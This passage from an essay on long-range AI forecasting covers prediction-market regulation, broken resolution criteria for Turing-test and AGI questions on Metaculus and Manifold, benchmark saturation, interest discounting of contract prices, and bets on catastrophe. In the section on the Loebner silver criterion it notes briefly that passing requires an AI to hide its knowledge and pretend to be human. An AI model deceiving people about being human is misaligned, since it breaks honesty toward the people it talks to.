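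Congress could change the law more permanently. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The Congressional Review Act lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a recent rule, including one issued in the last weeks of the previous Congress, and then bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. But the president would have to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. President Trump appointed Selig, so the December rule will probably survive until at least January 2029 unless the dispute over sports divides the parties internally. After that, a new president and a sympathetic Congress could ban sports contracts, move them to the states or rewrite the Special Rule. Congress can act quickly when an industry objects, as it did with the box-office ban.

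A ban on sports contracts would not directly affect AI contracts, but it could damage the exchange that lists them. Sieroty reports that Kalshi handled $20.1 billion of trading in November, about 65% of the market, and that sports made up 58% of Kalshi's trading. At the start of 2026 the sports share was 91%. The other 42% in November comes to $8.4 billion, more than all licensed exchanges traded in sports the previous December. Kalshi could probably survive without sports as a smaller business, although the midterm elections may have made its other trading unusually high that month. States that won in court might also try to collect penalties for the years when Kalshi offered sports contracts without their permission.

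## AI questions whose resolution criteria stopped working

A license can keep an exchange running until 2036, but somebody still has to decide whether an AI system has met a contract's terms. This has already been a problem for long-term AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Both sites stayed open and people kept forecasting, but the contest behind one question ended, the creator of a series of 25 markets left the site, and tests that had looked very hard when the questions opened became too easy for AI systems.

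### The "silver" Turing test and the end of the Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner started an annual contest based on the Turing test. Judges chatted by text with computer programs and with people, and the program that seemed most human won a few thousand dollars. Loebner also offered one-time prizes of $25,000 for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person, and $100,000 for the first they couldn't tell from a person when the test included images and sound as well as text. He planned to end the contest when somebody won the larger prize, but nobody won either.

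The Loebner Prize was always an unreliable basis for a forecasting question. Loebner held the contest in his New York apartment in 2004 and 2005, and it last ran in its traditional form in 2018. In 2019 it had no human contestants, and members of the public talked to chatbots that they knew were chatbots. The prize has not run since.

Metaculus based its question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* on the smaller one-time prize, known as the silver. By December 2024, the question had closed to forecasts but had not yet been resolved. It had forecasts from 791 people and a community median of 60%.

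A 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the traditional final. Four judges met four bots and four people over four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one person. A bot that fooled half the judges won silver.

With only four judges, luck mattered a great deal. If a bot imitated people perfectly, every judge would be guessing, and the bot would have a 69% chance (11/16) of fooling at least two of the four, as silver required. A much weaker bot that fooled each judge 30% of the time would still win silver in 35% of contests, and would have an 88% chance of winning at least once if entered five years in a row. Whether anyone won by 2026 therefore depended partly on how many contests took place, and there were none of this kind after 2018.

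That left Metaculus's administrators with three unattractive choices:

- They could resolve the question No because nobody had staged a qualifying contest, which would penalize forecasters who were right about AI.
- They could resolve it Yes on the strength of some similar test, and would then have to decide how similar was similar enough.
- They could void it, and 791 people would get no score.

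The 60% median reflected both forecasters' opinions about chatbots and their guesses about which of these the administrators would choose. Metaculus resolved a related question about the silver medal itself as Ambiguous.

A third question is about how many years will pass between the silver test and an AGI system, so no one can answer it without a date for that test. In October 2025, Metaculus still showed a forecast of 1.33 years from 41 people, next to its newer question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The newer question does not depend on a prize and stays open until 2100. Its estimate at the time was May 10, 2029.

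### "Weakly general" AI since 2020

The silver test is also part of one of the best-known AI questions on Metaculus, a 2020 question about when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to meet four criteria, which have aged differently.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes two of them. One is to solve the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture and without explicit training. The mathematics is now easy for AI systems, which have solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is much harder to check that a system had no explicit training, because developers rarely publish their training data and old exam questions are widely available online.

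Another criterion is to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game. This is easy to verify, but the same system must have all the required skills, so a specialized game-playing program isn't enough. Somebody has to have a general model play the game, and companies have little commercial reason to do this.

The third is to reliably pass a Turing test of the Loebner silver standard. The 2023 post describes this as the hardest of the four, because the judges are trying to expose the machine and can concentrate on any weakness they find. It adds that a capable system has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the contest five times, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. A bot that gave the exact figure would seem less human than one that said it had no idea.

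The criteria conflict, because the better a system gets at mathematics, the more it has to pretend to be human. AI companies have reasons to train their models not to do this. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* argued that a test that rewards deception will therefore come out "a year or two late".

The post was too confident about some of the difficulty. In the UC San Diego study of Turing tests, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to act like a person. But those conversations were much shorter than the Loebner final's, so the study does not meet the silver standard. The criterion can still be met now that the prize has ended, because it also covers equivalent tests, but someone has to stage one and the administrators have to agree that it is equivalent.

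### How the medians moved

Metaculus also has a stricter question, on the first "general" AI system. The medians for the two questions have moved like this:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

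The first three rows come from The Decoder, and the last two from copies of Metaculus' question list.

Part of the early movement may be due to changes in who was forecasting. According to The Decoder, the weaker question began with about 20 forecasters and had 747 by 2023. By July 2026 it had about 1,800. But language models were improving very quickly when the forecast jumped almost 17 years between 2022 and 2023, and their progress probably explains most of the jump.

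The later movement is harder to interpret. The 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026. That month passed, and in June 2026 the median was more than two years further away, although AI had become far more capable. Forecasters may have decided that the abilities were harder than they had thought, or realized that nobody was arranging the tests, and the median doesn't show which.

Then the median fell by almost ten months between June and July. The wording hadn't changed, so forecasters must have been responding to new evidence about AI or about how generously administrators would judge it. In July, the middle half of Metaculus' forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. The question had been open for six years, and forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that a system would qualify within a couple of months.

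### Three ways to settle "general AI"

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter question and its criteria from Metaculus. A single system has to be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and judges try to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
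- Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer test by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in another test, APPS, on the first answer.

These criteria allow for some problems. A "sufficiently similar" test or demonstration can satisfy the first two, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. The two test-score criteria leave much less room for interpretation.

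The question resolves in one of three ways, whichever comes first. Somebody demonstrates a system that meets every criterion, developers state confidently and credibly that their system could meet them, or a committee decides by majority vote. The question's author sits on the committee with two AI experts whom the author chooses. The resolution date is the day the public first learned about the system and what it could do, so the committee could meet in 2033 and settle on a date in 2031.

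Each route makes up for a weakness in the others. Hardly anyone will pay to have a general-purpose system build a model Ferrari to settle a forecast, so the second route accepts the developers' word instead of a demonstration. That saves work but gives a lot of influence to companies that may want publicity or want to avoid it. The committee can act if the companies stay silent, but it depends on one person remaining available and interested, and the published criteria name no substitute. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test, by contrast, provided for replacing an absent bettor.

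The criteria may also fail to measure what people want to know. A system could replace most office workers and still be unable to assemble a model car, and another could pass all four tests without being able to carry out a long project on its own.

Other forecasts depend on this date. In July 2026 Metaculus listed questions about the American employment rate, extreme poverty and human extinction "five years after AGI", each answered by between 28 and 168 people. If two reasonable committees could place AGI three years apart, they would also measure these outcomes three years apart, possibly in very different economies. Annulling the main question could leave the others with no starting date.

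### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks, which are tests of AI systems, are attractive resolution criteria because they produce a number, but a score of 90% can mean different things in 2021 and 2031.

The published questions end up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. If the answer key were wrong for 30% of the questions in one subject, a system that knew the subject perfectly would score about 70% and fail the 75% requirement, while a system that had memorized the key could score 100% and pass. Developers also tend to stop reporting results on old tests once most systems do well, so in 2031 someone might have to run a test that the field no longer uses.

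The reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 stopped being a useful measure long before a ten-year question could have resolved. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. In July 2026, 755 Metaculus forecasters predicted a best score of 96.5% before 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between 94.4% and 98.3%.

That question will probably resolve without dispute, so in one sense the benchmark works. But forecasters expected the best system to nearly complete the test within months, and they were arguing over the last few points. A question opened in 2025 about ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2035 would have lost most of its interest in little more than a year.

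### Sources that disappear

Questions also depend on the organizations and web pages that publish the answer. The 2023 post on the Loebner silver prize had to rely on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for the contest's format. A resolver holding an equivalent contest would also need the archived rules, and might never have found them if nobody had saved them.

Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on a media outlet's reporting. If the outlet no longer exists, the question resolves as ambiguous unless its author has written a fallback. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend fallbacks for this reason.

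Naming a second source makes a question much more likely to stay resolvable for ten years. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of disappearing in any year, about the rate for listed companies. One source then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. With two independent sources, the chance that at least one lasts is 84%, and with three it is 94%. Two pages on the same website are not independent, and neither are two newspapers that rely on the same agency.

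Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, allows an "equivalent test" if Long Bets no longer exists. If the result is still unclear, Manifold's moderators may decide or cancel the market. A weakness of this fallback is that it keeps the question open only by leaving the hard decision to someone else.

### Markets without a creator

The person who could explain a question's criteria may also have left. A Manifold user called RemNi created 25 markets on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before various years, the latest being 2048, and nine on superintelligence, then deleted the account. The criteria for the market on AGI before 2036 include learning quickly, and traders had nobody left to ask what that meant.

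In 2025 a Manifold moderator suggested that the AGI markets should copy the answer to another market on the site, *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. That market had attracted about 1,100 traders and supplied the large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page, but its criteria were officially still a draft.

Many traders objected that they had bet on RemNi's description, which doesn't mention a Turing test. Some preferred the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do anything a person could do in a job over the internet. Another trader thought this was still too weak, since a system might do useful work without learning from experience. One wondered why the creator's departure should change anything, since the criteria looked clear enough. The moderator replied that nobody wanted to change the criteria, only to settle what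 the words meant.

The moderator disclosed a conflict of interest. They had bet heavily on No and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet, so they leaned toward the Turing test to avoid any suspicion of bias. Their bets therefore influenced the choice of definition, though in the opposite direction from what people would suspect.

Earlier in the discussion under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader proposed cancelling all the markets and starting again with better criteria. The trader wanted moderators without positions to handle this, because people were already trading on the differences between these markets and the ones that might supply the new definition. The trader also thought that anyone holding the 2031 market should have the same say as people in the market about to close. Someone else asked whether anyone had contacted RemNi. The moderator had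 assumed that a person with a deleted account was unreachable.

On November 2, 2025, the moderators adopted a rule for resolving RemNi's markets, recorded in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. They would first check another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market resolved No for a given year and all the years before it, RemNi's market for that date would also resolve No. If it resolved Yes, the moderators would look into the details.

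The rule sensibly saves effort by settling the years in which nobody thinks AGI has arrived, but deciding when it has arrived will still be difficult. If AGI arrives in 2031, the markets for 2032 through 2048 will all depend on the same judgment by whoever is moderating Manifold then.

The rule also adds another dependency. The creator of the baseline market counts AGI as arriving when AI covers almost the whole range of trade-offs between a worker's cost and quality, so that a person could beat it only by being an expensive superstar or extremely cheap. The definition is thoughtful, but one trader sold a position because applying it would take judgment calls. The creator has promised to hand the final decision to somebody else "if needed", but admits that traders have to trust the creator to decide when that is.

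### How Metaculus handles unclear cases

Metaculus tries to avoid situations like this by giving question authors no authority over the answer. By that standard, a new question could not use a committee like the one in the general AI question.

The site also discourages changes after a question opens, since people have already made forecasts on the old wording. It normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. The AGI questions need that exception. Questioning a single bot under the old Loebner format would take 100 minutes of judges' time (four judges for 25 minutes each), plus the time to recruit them. Someone in the 2030s will have to agree that the questions are still important enough to justify the exception.

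When a case is unclear, administrators start with the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. They do this for fairness, because if two careful forecasters reasonably read the same words differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The community median is also less useful when people are forecasting different events. Administrators therefore look for a reasonable reading of the text, and void the question if they can't find one that fits what happened. Metaculus began distinguishing Annulled questions from Ambiguous ones in April 2023.

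This distinction is hard to apply to the silver test because the question fits both categories. The facts are clear and the prize ended, which is grounds for Annulled. But it could also be Ambiguous, because nobody knows whether a chatbot could have fooled half the judges.

### Fixed wording or a judge

According to Rethink Priorities, a platform can either void an ambiguous question or let an arbiter decide in the spirit of the question. For a ten-year AI question, this choice begins when someone writes the criteria.

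Fixed wording keeps the resolver's interests and moods out of the answer and protects forecasters if the resolver's standards drift. The Decoder mentions computer scientist Larry Tesler's observation that AI is always whatever computers can't yet do. A resolver in 2036 who is used to remarkable systems might easily decide that a system from 2031 had never been general. The old wording would hold the resolver to what forecasters meant by "general" when they made their forecasts. It would also let people compare a median from 2020 with one from 2026, because both would refer to the same event.

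But fixed wording rewards people for spotting loopholes and keeping quiet about them. The usual advice on Manifold is to ask the creator before trading, but a commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explains why a trader might not want to. The creator's answer is public, so somebody else may trade on it first and take the profit. Careful drafting cannot remove every gap either. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* considers a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power, which could depend on whether he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". That wording leaves it unclear whether getting stuck in an elevator and missing an important meeting would count. When sites resolve thousands of markets a month, some are bound to depend on cases like this.

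More precise wording can make a question worse. The silver question could have included a rule that it resolves No if the Loebner Prize stops running. The answer would then have been indisputable, but readers would have learned nothing about AI from it.

A judge can avoid that result by accepting a different contest as a fair substitute, but then forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system will meet a strict definition of AGI before 2030 and a 50% chance that one will meet a looser definition. If people think the judge is equally likely to use either, the forecast should be 30%. A reader who sees only the 30% can't work out the probability for either definition.

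Delegating resolution to an outside judge works well for short questions. The creator of Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* took the prediction from a Forbes column by Rob Toews and promised to follow whatever Toews decided at the end of 2025, even if everyone else disagreed. The market resolved No that December. Since the creator had no power over the result, they felt free to bet on it. A ten-year question resolved this way would require Toews to keep writing the column for the whole decade.

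Voiding a question is the cautious choice, but it has drawbacks too. Rethink Priorities notes that it gives people less incentive to take part. One trader in the AGI discussion said that having profits "randomly clawed back years later makes the site worse". Voiding also gives people who are losing a motive to claim that the criteria were always unclear.

A ten-year question is probably best resolved by its written criteria when they give a clear answer, and by a judge only when they don't. Suppose the criteria have a 60% chance of still working in 2036 and give the right answer when they do, and a judge gets 80% of cases right. The criteria alone would resolve the question correctly 60% of the time and a judge alone 80%, while using a judge only when the criteria fail would get 92% right (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8). The judge might do worse than 80% because they would see only the hard cases, but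 even a judge who did no better than a coin flip would bring the total to 80%.

A question's author can make the judge's job easier by writing down what the test is for. The silver question could have said that if the prize ended, any contest would count as long as it had at least four judges, let each of them question the machine for 25 minutes, and included people trying to prove they were human. The judge would then only have to decide whether a contest met those conditions. A judge who had no money on the question and had to publish reasons would be easier to trust than a moderator with a large bet. A few platforms have also considered standing councils to decide such cases.

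This arrangement doesn't help when the wording still gives a clear answer that nobody cares about, such as a score on an outdated benchmark. A judge who overrode the wording would be changing the question that people had forecast in good faith. It is better to let the old question resolve as written and open a new one with a better test, even though the new one starts with no forecast history.

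## What a price set years ahead can say about AI

Even with sound criteria and a fair judge, the price of a ten-year AI contract is a poor guide to the chance of the event. Traders could have earned interest on their money elsewhere, and the price reflects that lost interest as well as their opinions about AI.

### The discount on a distant dollar

Suppose money earns r a year in a safe investment and the exchange pays nothing on collateral. A contract pays one dollar in T years if an event with probability p happens. A dollar invested today grows to (1 + r)^T, so a trader who wants to do at least as well by buying Yes will pay at most

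p / (1 + r)^T.

A dollar invested at 4% a year grows to $1.48 in ten years. A trader who thinks an AI milestone has a 90% chance will therefore pay up to 61 cents for a contract that pays $1 in ten years if the milestone is reached, and one who is certain of it will pay up to 68 cents.

The prices of unlikely events, by contrast, can stay too high. Someone who buys No at 98 cents and wins earns two cents in ten years, or about 0.2% a year, so if Yes trades at two cents when the true chance is nearly zero, hardly anyone has a reason to correct it. Gebele and Matthes (2026) report in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that No traded at around 96 cents for months in Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Someone who bought No at that price could earn about 4.2% by waiting most of a year, so the price didn't have to mean that buyers saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

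The formula gives only the most that each side will pay. A Yes and a No together cost a dollar, but the pair is worth 68 cents to two traders who each want a 4% annual return. If they agree about the odds, no price suits them both. They will trade only if they disagree by enough, enjoy betting or ignore the lost interest.

### Who stays out of the market

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how much disagreement a trade needs. Let β be what a dollar would have grown to by the end, and P the price of Yes. A trader who cares only about expected profit buys Yes if they think the chance is above βP, and No if they think it is below 1 − β(1 − P). Everyone in between stays out. For ten years at 4%, the limits are:

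| Price of Yes | Buys Yes if they think the chance is above | Buys No if they think the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 30% | Never |
| 50 cents | 74% | 26% |
| 61 cents | 90% | 42% |
| 80 cents | Never | 70% |

Traders who want a return of 4% a year won't buy No when Yes costs less than about 32 cents, or Yes when it costs more than about 68 cents, even if they are sure they would win. Prices outside that range depend on traders who accept a lower return or hope to sell early at a profit, and the model leaves those traders out.

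The model also explains why prices drift toward 50 cents. The side that looks likely to win costs more, so traders would give up more interest by buying it and are more likely to stay out. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders with β at 1.1 and 1.2 and found the strongest distortion near zero and one. At 4% annual interest, β reaches 1.2 in under five years, so a ten-year contract is well outside the range they tested.

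AI also makes r hard to guess. Suppose investments triple over the decade if a milestone arrives and grow by 48% if it doesn't. With a 90% chance of arrival, a dollar invested grows to about $2.85 on average. The most a trader would pay for Yes is then 32 cents, compared with 61 cents if investments grew by 48% either way. People who expect AI to transform the economy may prefer to buy shares instead.

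### Adding the risk of closure

As PredictIt's traders found, the price also depends on what holders receive if the platform closes. Let h be the yearly closure rate, and k the share of a contract's market value that holders recover. In a given year, the platform survives with probability 1 − h, or closes and pays k times the contract's value. The most a trader will pay becomes

p × [(1 − h(1 − k)) / (1 + r)]^T.

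With a 5% closure rate and 4% interest, the ten-year example works out like this:

| What holders recover at closure | 90% chance | Certain event |
|---|---|---|
| Full market value | 61 cents | 68 cents |
| 80% of market value, after a rush to sell | 55 cents | 61 cents |
| Nothing | 36 cents | 40 cents |

Early settlement at a fair market price costs the average holder nothing, because they can invest the money elsewhere for the remaining years. Intrade's members may have ended up near the first row, if they got their balances back as the company announced. The risk of losing funds is much worse for holders. With it, a contract on an event with the same 90% chance is worth 36 cents, which a reader could easily mistake for a forecast that the event probably won't happen.

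Early settlement at the market price hurts traders who know more than the crowd. Suppose a trader correctly gives a milestone a 90% chance, while the market price is 50 cents and stays there. If the platform has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a contract that pays $1 if the milestone happens has an expected payout of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 cents, before any discount for waiting. Closure risk therefore cuts the trader's expected profit by 40%, from 40 cents to 24.

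### How accurate prices are at longer horizons

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets, all lasting more than a month. Prices were reasonably accurate near the end of a market. Earlier on, likely events happened more often than their prices implied, and unlikely events less often. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) identifies the markets as Intrade's and puts the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Only traders willing to accept a low return could profit from it.

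Newer platforms show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures it on Kalshi and Polymarket with a slope that equals 1 when prices match outcomes and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents. The average slope was 0.99 in a market's last hour and 1.32 more than a month before its end. At a slope of 1.32, contracts priced at 90 cents would pay out about 95% of the time, and those at 10 cents about 5%.

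Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from ordinary forecasting error. They took Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days, and dropped those that later reversed sharply. They used the highest prices at each distance from settlement to estimate what traders would pay for a nearly certain dollar. The estimates imply that traders wanted an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly Gebele and Matthes defined "highest". At those rates, a certain event ten years away would trade at 74, 65 or 51 cents.

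These estimates are probably a little high, because any remaining doubt about an outcome looks the same in the price as a demand for interest. They also come mostly from contracts with months to run, so applying them to ten years is a guess.

Correcting prices for the discount removed 48% to 88% of long contracts' tendency to underprice likely events, but it did much less for overall accuracy. Gebele and Matthes measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score worsened from 0.032 in the last 30 days to 0.107 more than 180 days out, and the correction improved the 0.107 by less than 1%. Long-range prices are therefore less accurate mainly because people know less about distant events, a problem that paying interest can't fix.

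### The study of a million forecasts

The largest study so far, by a team at Tel Aviv University under Michael Gilead, found more encouraging results when it compared 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus with what happened. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the data covered ten years and twelve subjects, and that a quarter of the way through a contract's life, probabilities already matched how often events happened. Later forecasts improved mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

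The preprint *The knowability of the future* suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The abstract published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is more cautious and mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". Forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

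The forecasters discussed earlier have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so AI may not follow the pattern for technology in general. That pattern might otherwise lead a reader to treat the prices of AI contracts as too high.

The study also provides little evidence about ten-year questions. A month-long contract is a quarter of the way through about a week after it opens, and hardly any ten-year question could open and settle within ten years of data.

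Studies of settled questions also have a selection problem. Suppose a platform lists 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?", and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the decade. After five years, 15 questions have settled Yes and none has settled No. Anyone who checked only those 15 would conclude that a 30% forecast was far too low.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a match between forecasts and outcomes is a weak standard. A market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would meet it perfectly without helping anyone predict a winner. Decker used the Brier score instead and found that Polymarket beat most other forecasts, apart from sports betting markets.

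Decker also asked whether more money makes prices more accurate. Traders who win on one Polymarket question tend to spend the winnings on subjects they already bet on, so Decker could treat lucky wins as random additions of money to other markets. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker acknowledges that larger markets may encourage people to build better forecasts over time. Still, a sudden subsidy for a 2036 AI contract might not make its price much more accurate.

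*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa market's prices with polls for five presidential elections. Maresca reports that the market was closer to the result than the poll 74% of the time, and that it clearly beat polls more than 100 days before the vote. But 100 days is much shorter than ten years, and Iowa's traders had polls to learn from.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Unlike AI, both subjects change little in most years.

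Rethink Priorities describes two ways to manage without long-term track records. Forecasters can predict earlier milestones that should be related to the distant event, or readers can trust people who have done well on short-term questions. Both seem sensible for AI, but each depends on a link between short-term and long-term questions that few people have been able to test.

### Interest, conversion and loans

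An exchange can reduce the discount by paying interest on open positions. If it pays i a year on a position's market value, a trader will pay up to p × [(1 + i) / (1 + r)]^T, and the discount disappears when i equals r. If the exchange pays 3% and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, the 90% contract is worth 82 cents to them instead of 61. A trader who expects 7% from shares would pay only 68 cents, even with 4% interest.

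According to Maresca, Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Kalshi can change its rate, so a trader in a 2036 contract has to guess what it will pay for ten years. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected long-running markets. Both calculate interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price halve earns interest on $250, not $500.

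Too few long contracts had settled by early 2026 to show whether interest made prices more accurate, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. The markets ran for either four days or two years, with and without interest, and all traders received the same information. Maresca knew the true probabilities and could compare prices with them.

| Market | Share of traders' wealth invested |
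|---|---|
| Four days | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 16.9% |
| Two years, with interest | 61.6% |

Interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait. But the bias from the wait was small, at 0.72 percentage points. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem. That is possible, since studies of real markets can't easily separate the effect of waiting from a lack of information. But language models may also be more patient or consistent than people, and Gebele and Matthes found a considerable discount among traders with real money at stake.

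Their evidence on interest is mixed. Nearly certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as they should if interest helps, but the two exchanges also differ in customers, fees and subjects. Polymarket's 4% interest produced no obvious improvement and may even be counterproductive. A trader can hold both Yes and No in an eligible market and collect 4% with little risk, so other contracts may have to offer higher returns to attract money.

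Polymarket has another remedy when a question has several answers and only one can be right. Suppose the answers are A, B and C, and a trader holds one No share on A and one on B. At least one of those shares must pay a dollar, and both will if C is right. The trader therefore has a guaranteed dollar plus the equivalent of a Yes share on C, so Polymarket can release the dollar at once.

Gebele and Matthes calculate that, for a question with n answers, this can divide the discount on a nearly certain No by n − 1. With ten answers, such a No would trade near 96 cents instead of 68. A question on the year an AI milestone will arrive could therefore give better prices for unlikely years than ten separate Yes-or-No contracts. Fees reduce the benefit, and a trader who holds a single Yes must still wait for the full payout.

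Manifold has used loans that return part of a trader's stake before a question settles, so the trader can bet it on other questions. Loans suit a play currency like Manifold's mana because nobody has to finance them with real dollars. But a trader who loses the original bet may already have lost the borrowed mana too.

### AI contracts and people with inside information

The discount favors AI contracts that settle soon. At 4% a year, a contract on which company will have the best model next month loses about a third of a cent per dollar to waiting, compared with 32 cents for a ten-year contract. Short deadlines also suit readers who monitor risks. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* describes short-term risk monitoring as the one area where bettors supply about as much information as readers want, with examples such as a military strike by Friday and a bank failure by the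 end of the month.

However, short AI contracts are more exposed to trading by AI companies' own staff. Any decision that a few people make in private carries the same risk. In October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets placed on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026).

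Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but usually only near the end of a question's term. An AI company's employee in 2027 has little private knowledge of 2036, and even a well-judged bet would tie up money for nine years. In late 2035, the same employee might know that a system will meet the criteria within weeks, and a bet would tie up money only until then. The price would then move sharply, but too late for anyone who needed the forecast for planning. Ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may also stay away, which would make the earlier prices less reliable.

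### Manifold's jump from 2032 to 2046

Play-money prices need just as much care to interpret. On Manifold's main AGI market, which depends on a high-quality Turing test, the expected year moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026, although AI systems had improved between those dates.

The expected year is the average of the answers, weighted by probability, and the last answer, 2049, also covers every later year. A small chance of a very late date pulls the average up. At one point Manifold displayed an expected year of 2031, although a trader calculated that 62% of the probability fell between 2025 and 2029, so the median was 2029 or earlier.

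The averaging can't explain the jump, though. If no answer is later than 2049 and the average is 2046, the chance of a date before 2036 is at most 3/14, or about 21%, and the median is 2043 or later. Traders must have moved a lot of probability to the latest years.

The most likely explanation is that people were betting on whether a suitable test would be held rather than on AI's abilities. Traders pointed out that nobody seemed to be planning one before the final session of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. If nobody establishes that a system can pass, the market resolves to 2049 however capable AI becomes. The market was also small enough for a few determined traders to have caused much of the change. Its total trading by May was about 1.1 million mana, or $1,100 at the 2024 rate.

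Metaculus showed no comparable jump, and its median for general AI moved to an earlier date between June and July 2026. A median is less sensitive to a few extreme dates, and no single user can move it by betting more. The Metaculus question can also resolve without anyone staging a test.

### Bets on catastrophe

A contract on human extinction would be useless even with perfect interest payments. Yes holders couldn't collect if AI killed everyone before 2036, and they would lose if it didn't. Yes would therefore be worth nothing whether the chance was 1% or 90%, except to someone who hopes to sell it to a more frightened trader. A low price would not show that traders feel safe. A price of 20 cents would not show that they are worried either, because the prospect of waiting years for a small profit could keep others from buying No and pushing the price down.

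Scoring sites have the same problem, since nobody would be left to receive a good score for predicting extinction. A forecaster who cares only about points should always answer close to 0% on such questions.

Smaller disasters are easier to bet on because most traders would survive to collect. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for a pandemic declaration that year reached 19% and fell to 5% after the first shock, Scientific American reports. In a severe AI disaster, though, the exchange might close or money might lose much of its value, so the price of Yes would understate the danger.

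One answer is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky could use the money even if he turned out to be right.

Terms like these give some information about both people's beliefs. Suppose someone lends a dollar for T years and receives R dollars back if the world survives, after inflation. If the lender could earn r elsewhere and the borrower could borrow at the same rate, the two sides break even when the chance of doom is

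1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

In Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, R is 2 and T is about 13. The break-even chance of doom is 50% if money earns nothing above inflation, about 35% if it earns 2% a year above inflation, and about 17% if it earns 4%. The bet makes sense for an optimist who puts the chance of doom below break-even and a pessimist who puts it above.

But the agreement is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who usually borrows on a credit card might accept it without worrying about AI. The lender must also trust that the borrower will be alive and able to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally solve this by holding collateral, but a pessimist who had to lock up $200 to receive $100 would have less money to spend before the end. Bets paid in advance therefore work best between people who know and trust each other, and are hard to turn into a public market with a price.

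## Which platforms lasted, and which design choices helped

Unlike Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, which needs only two people who trust each other, a public question needs a platform that lasts. The table covers nineteen platforms that opened to users, so it leaves out projects that ended before anyone could trade, such as the Pentagon's 2003 market.

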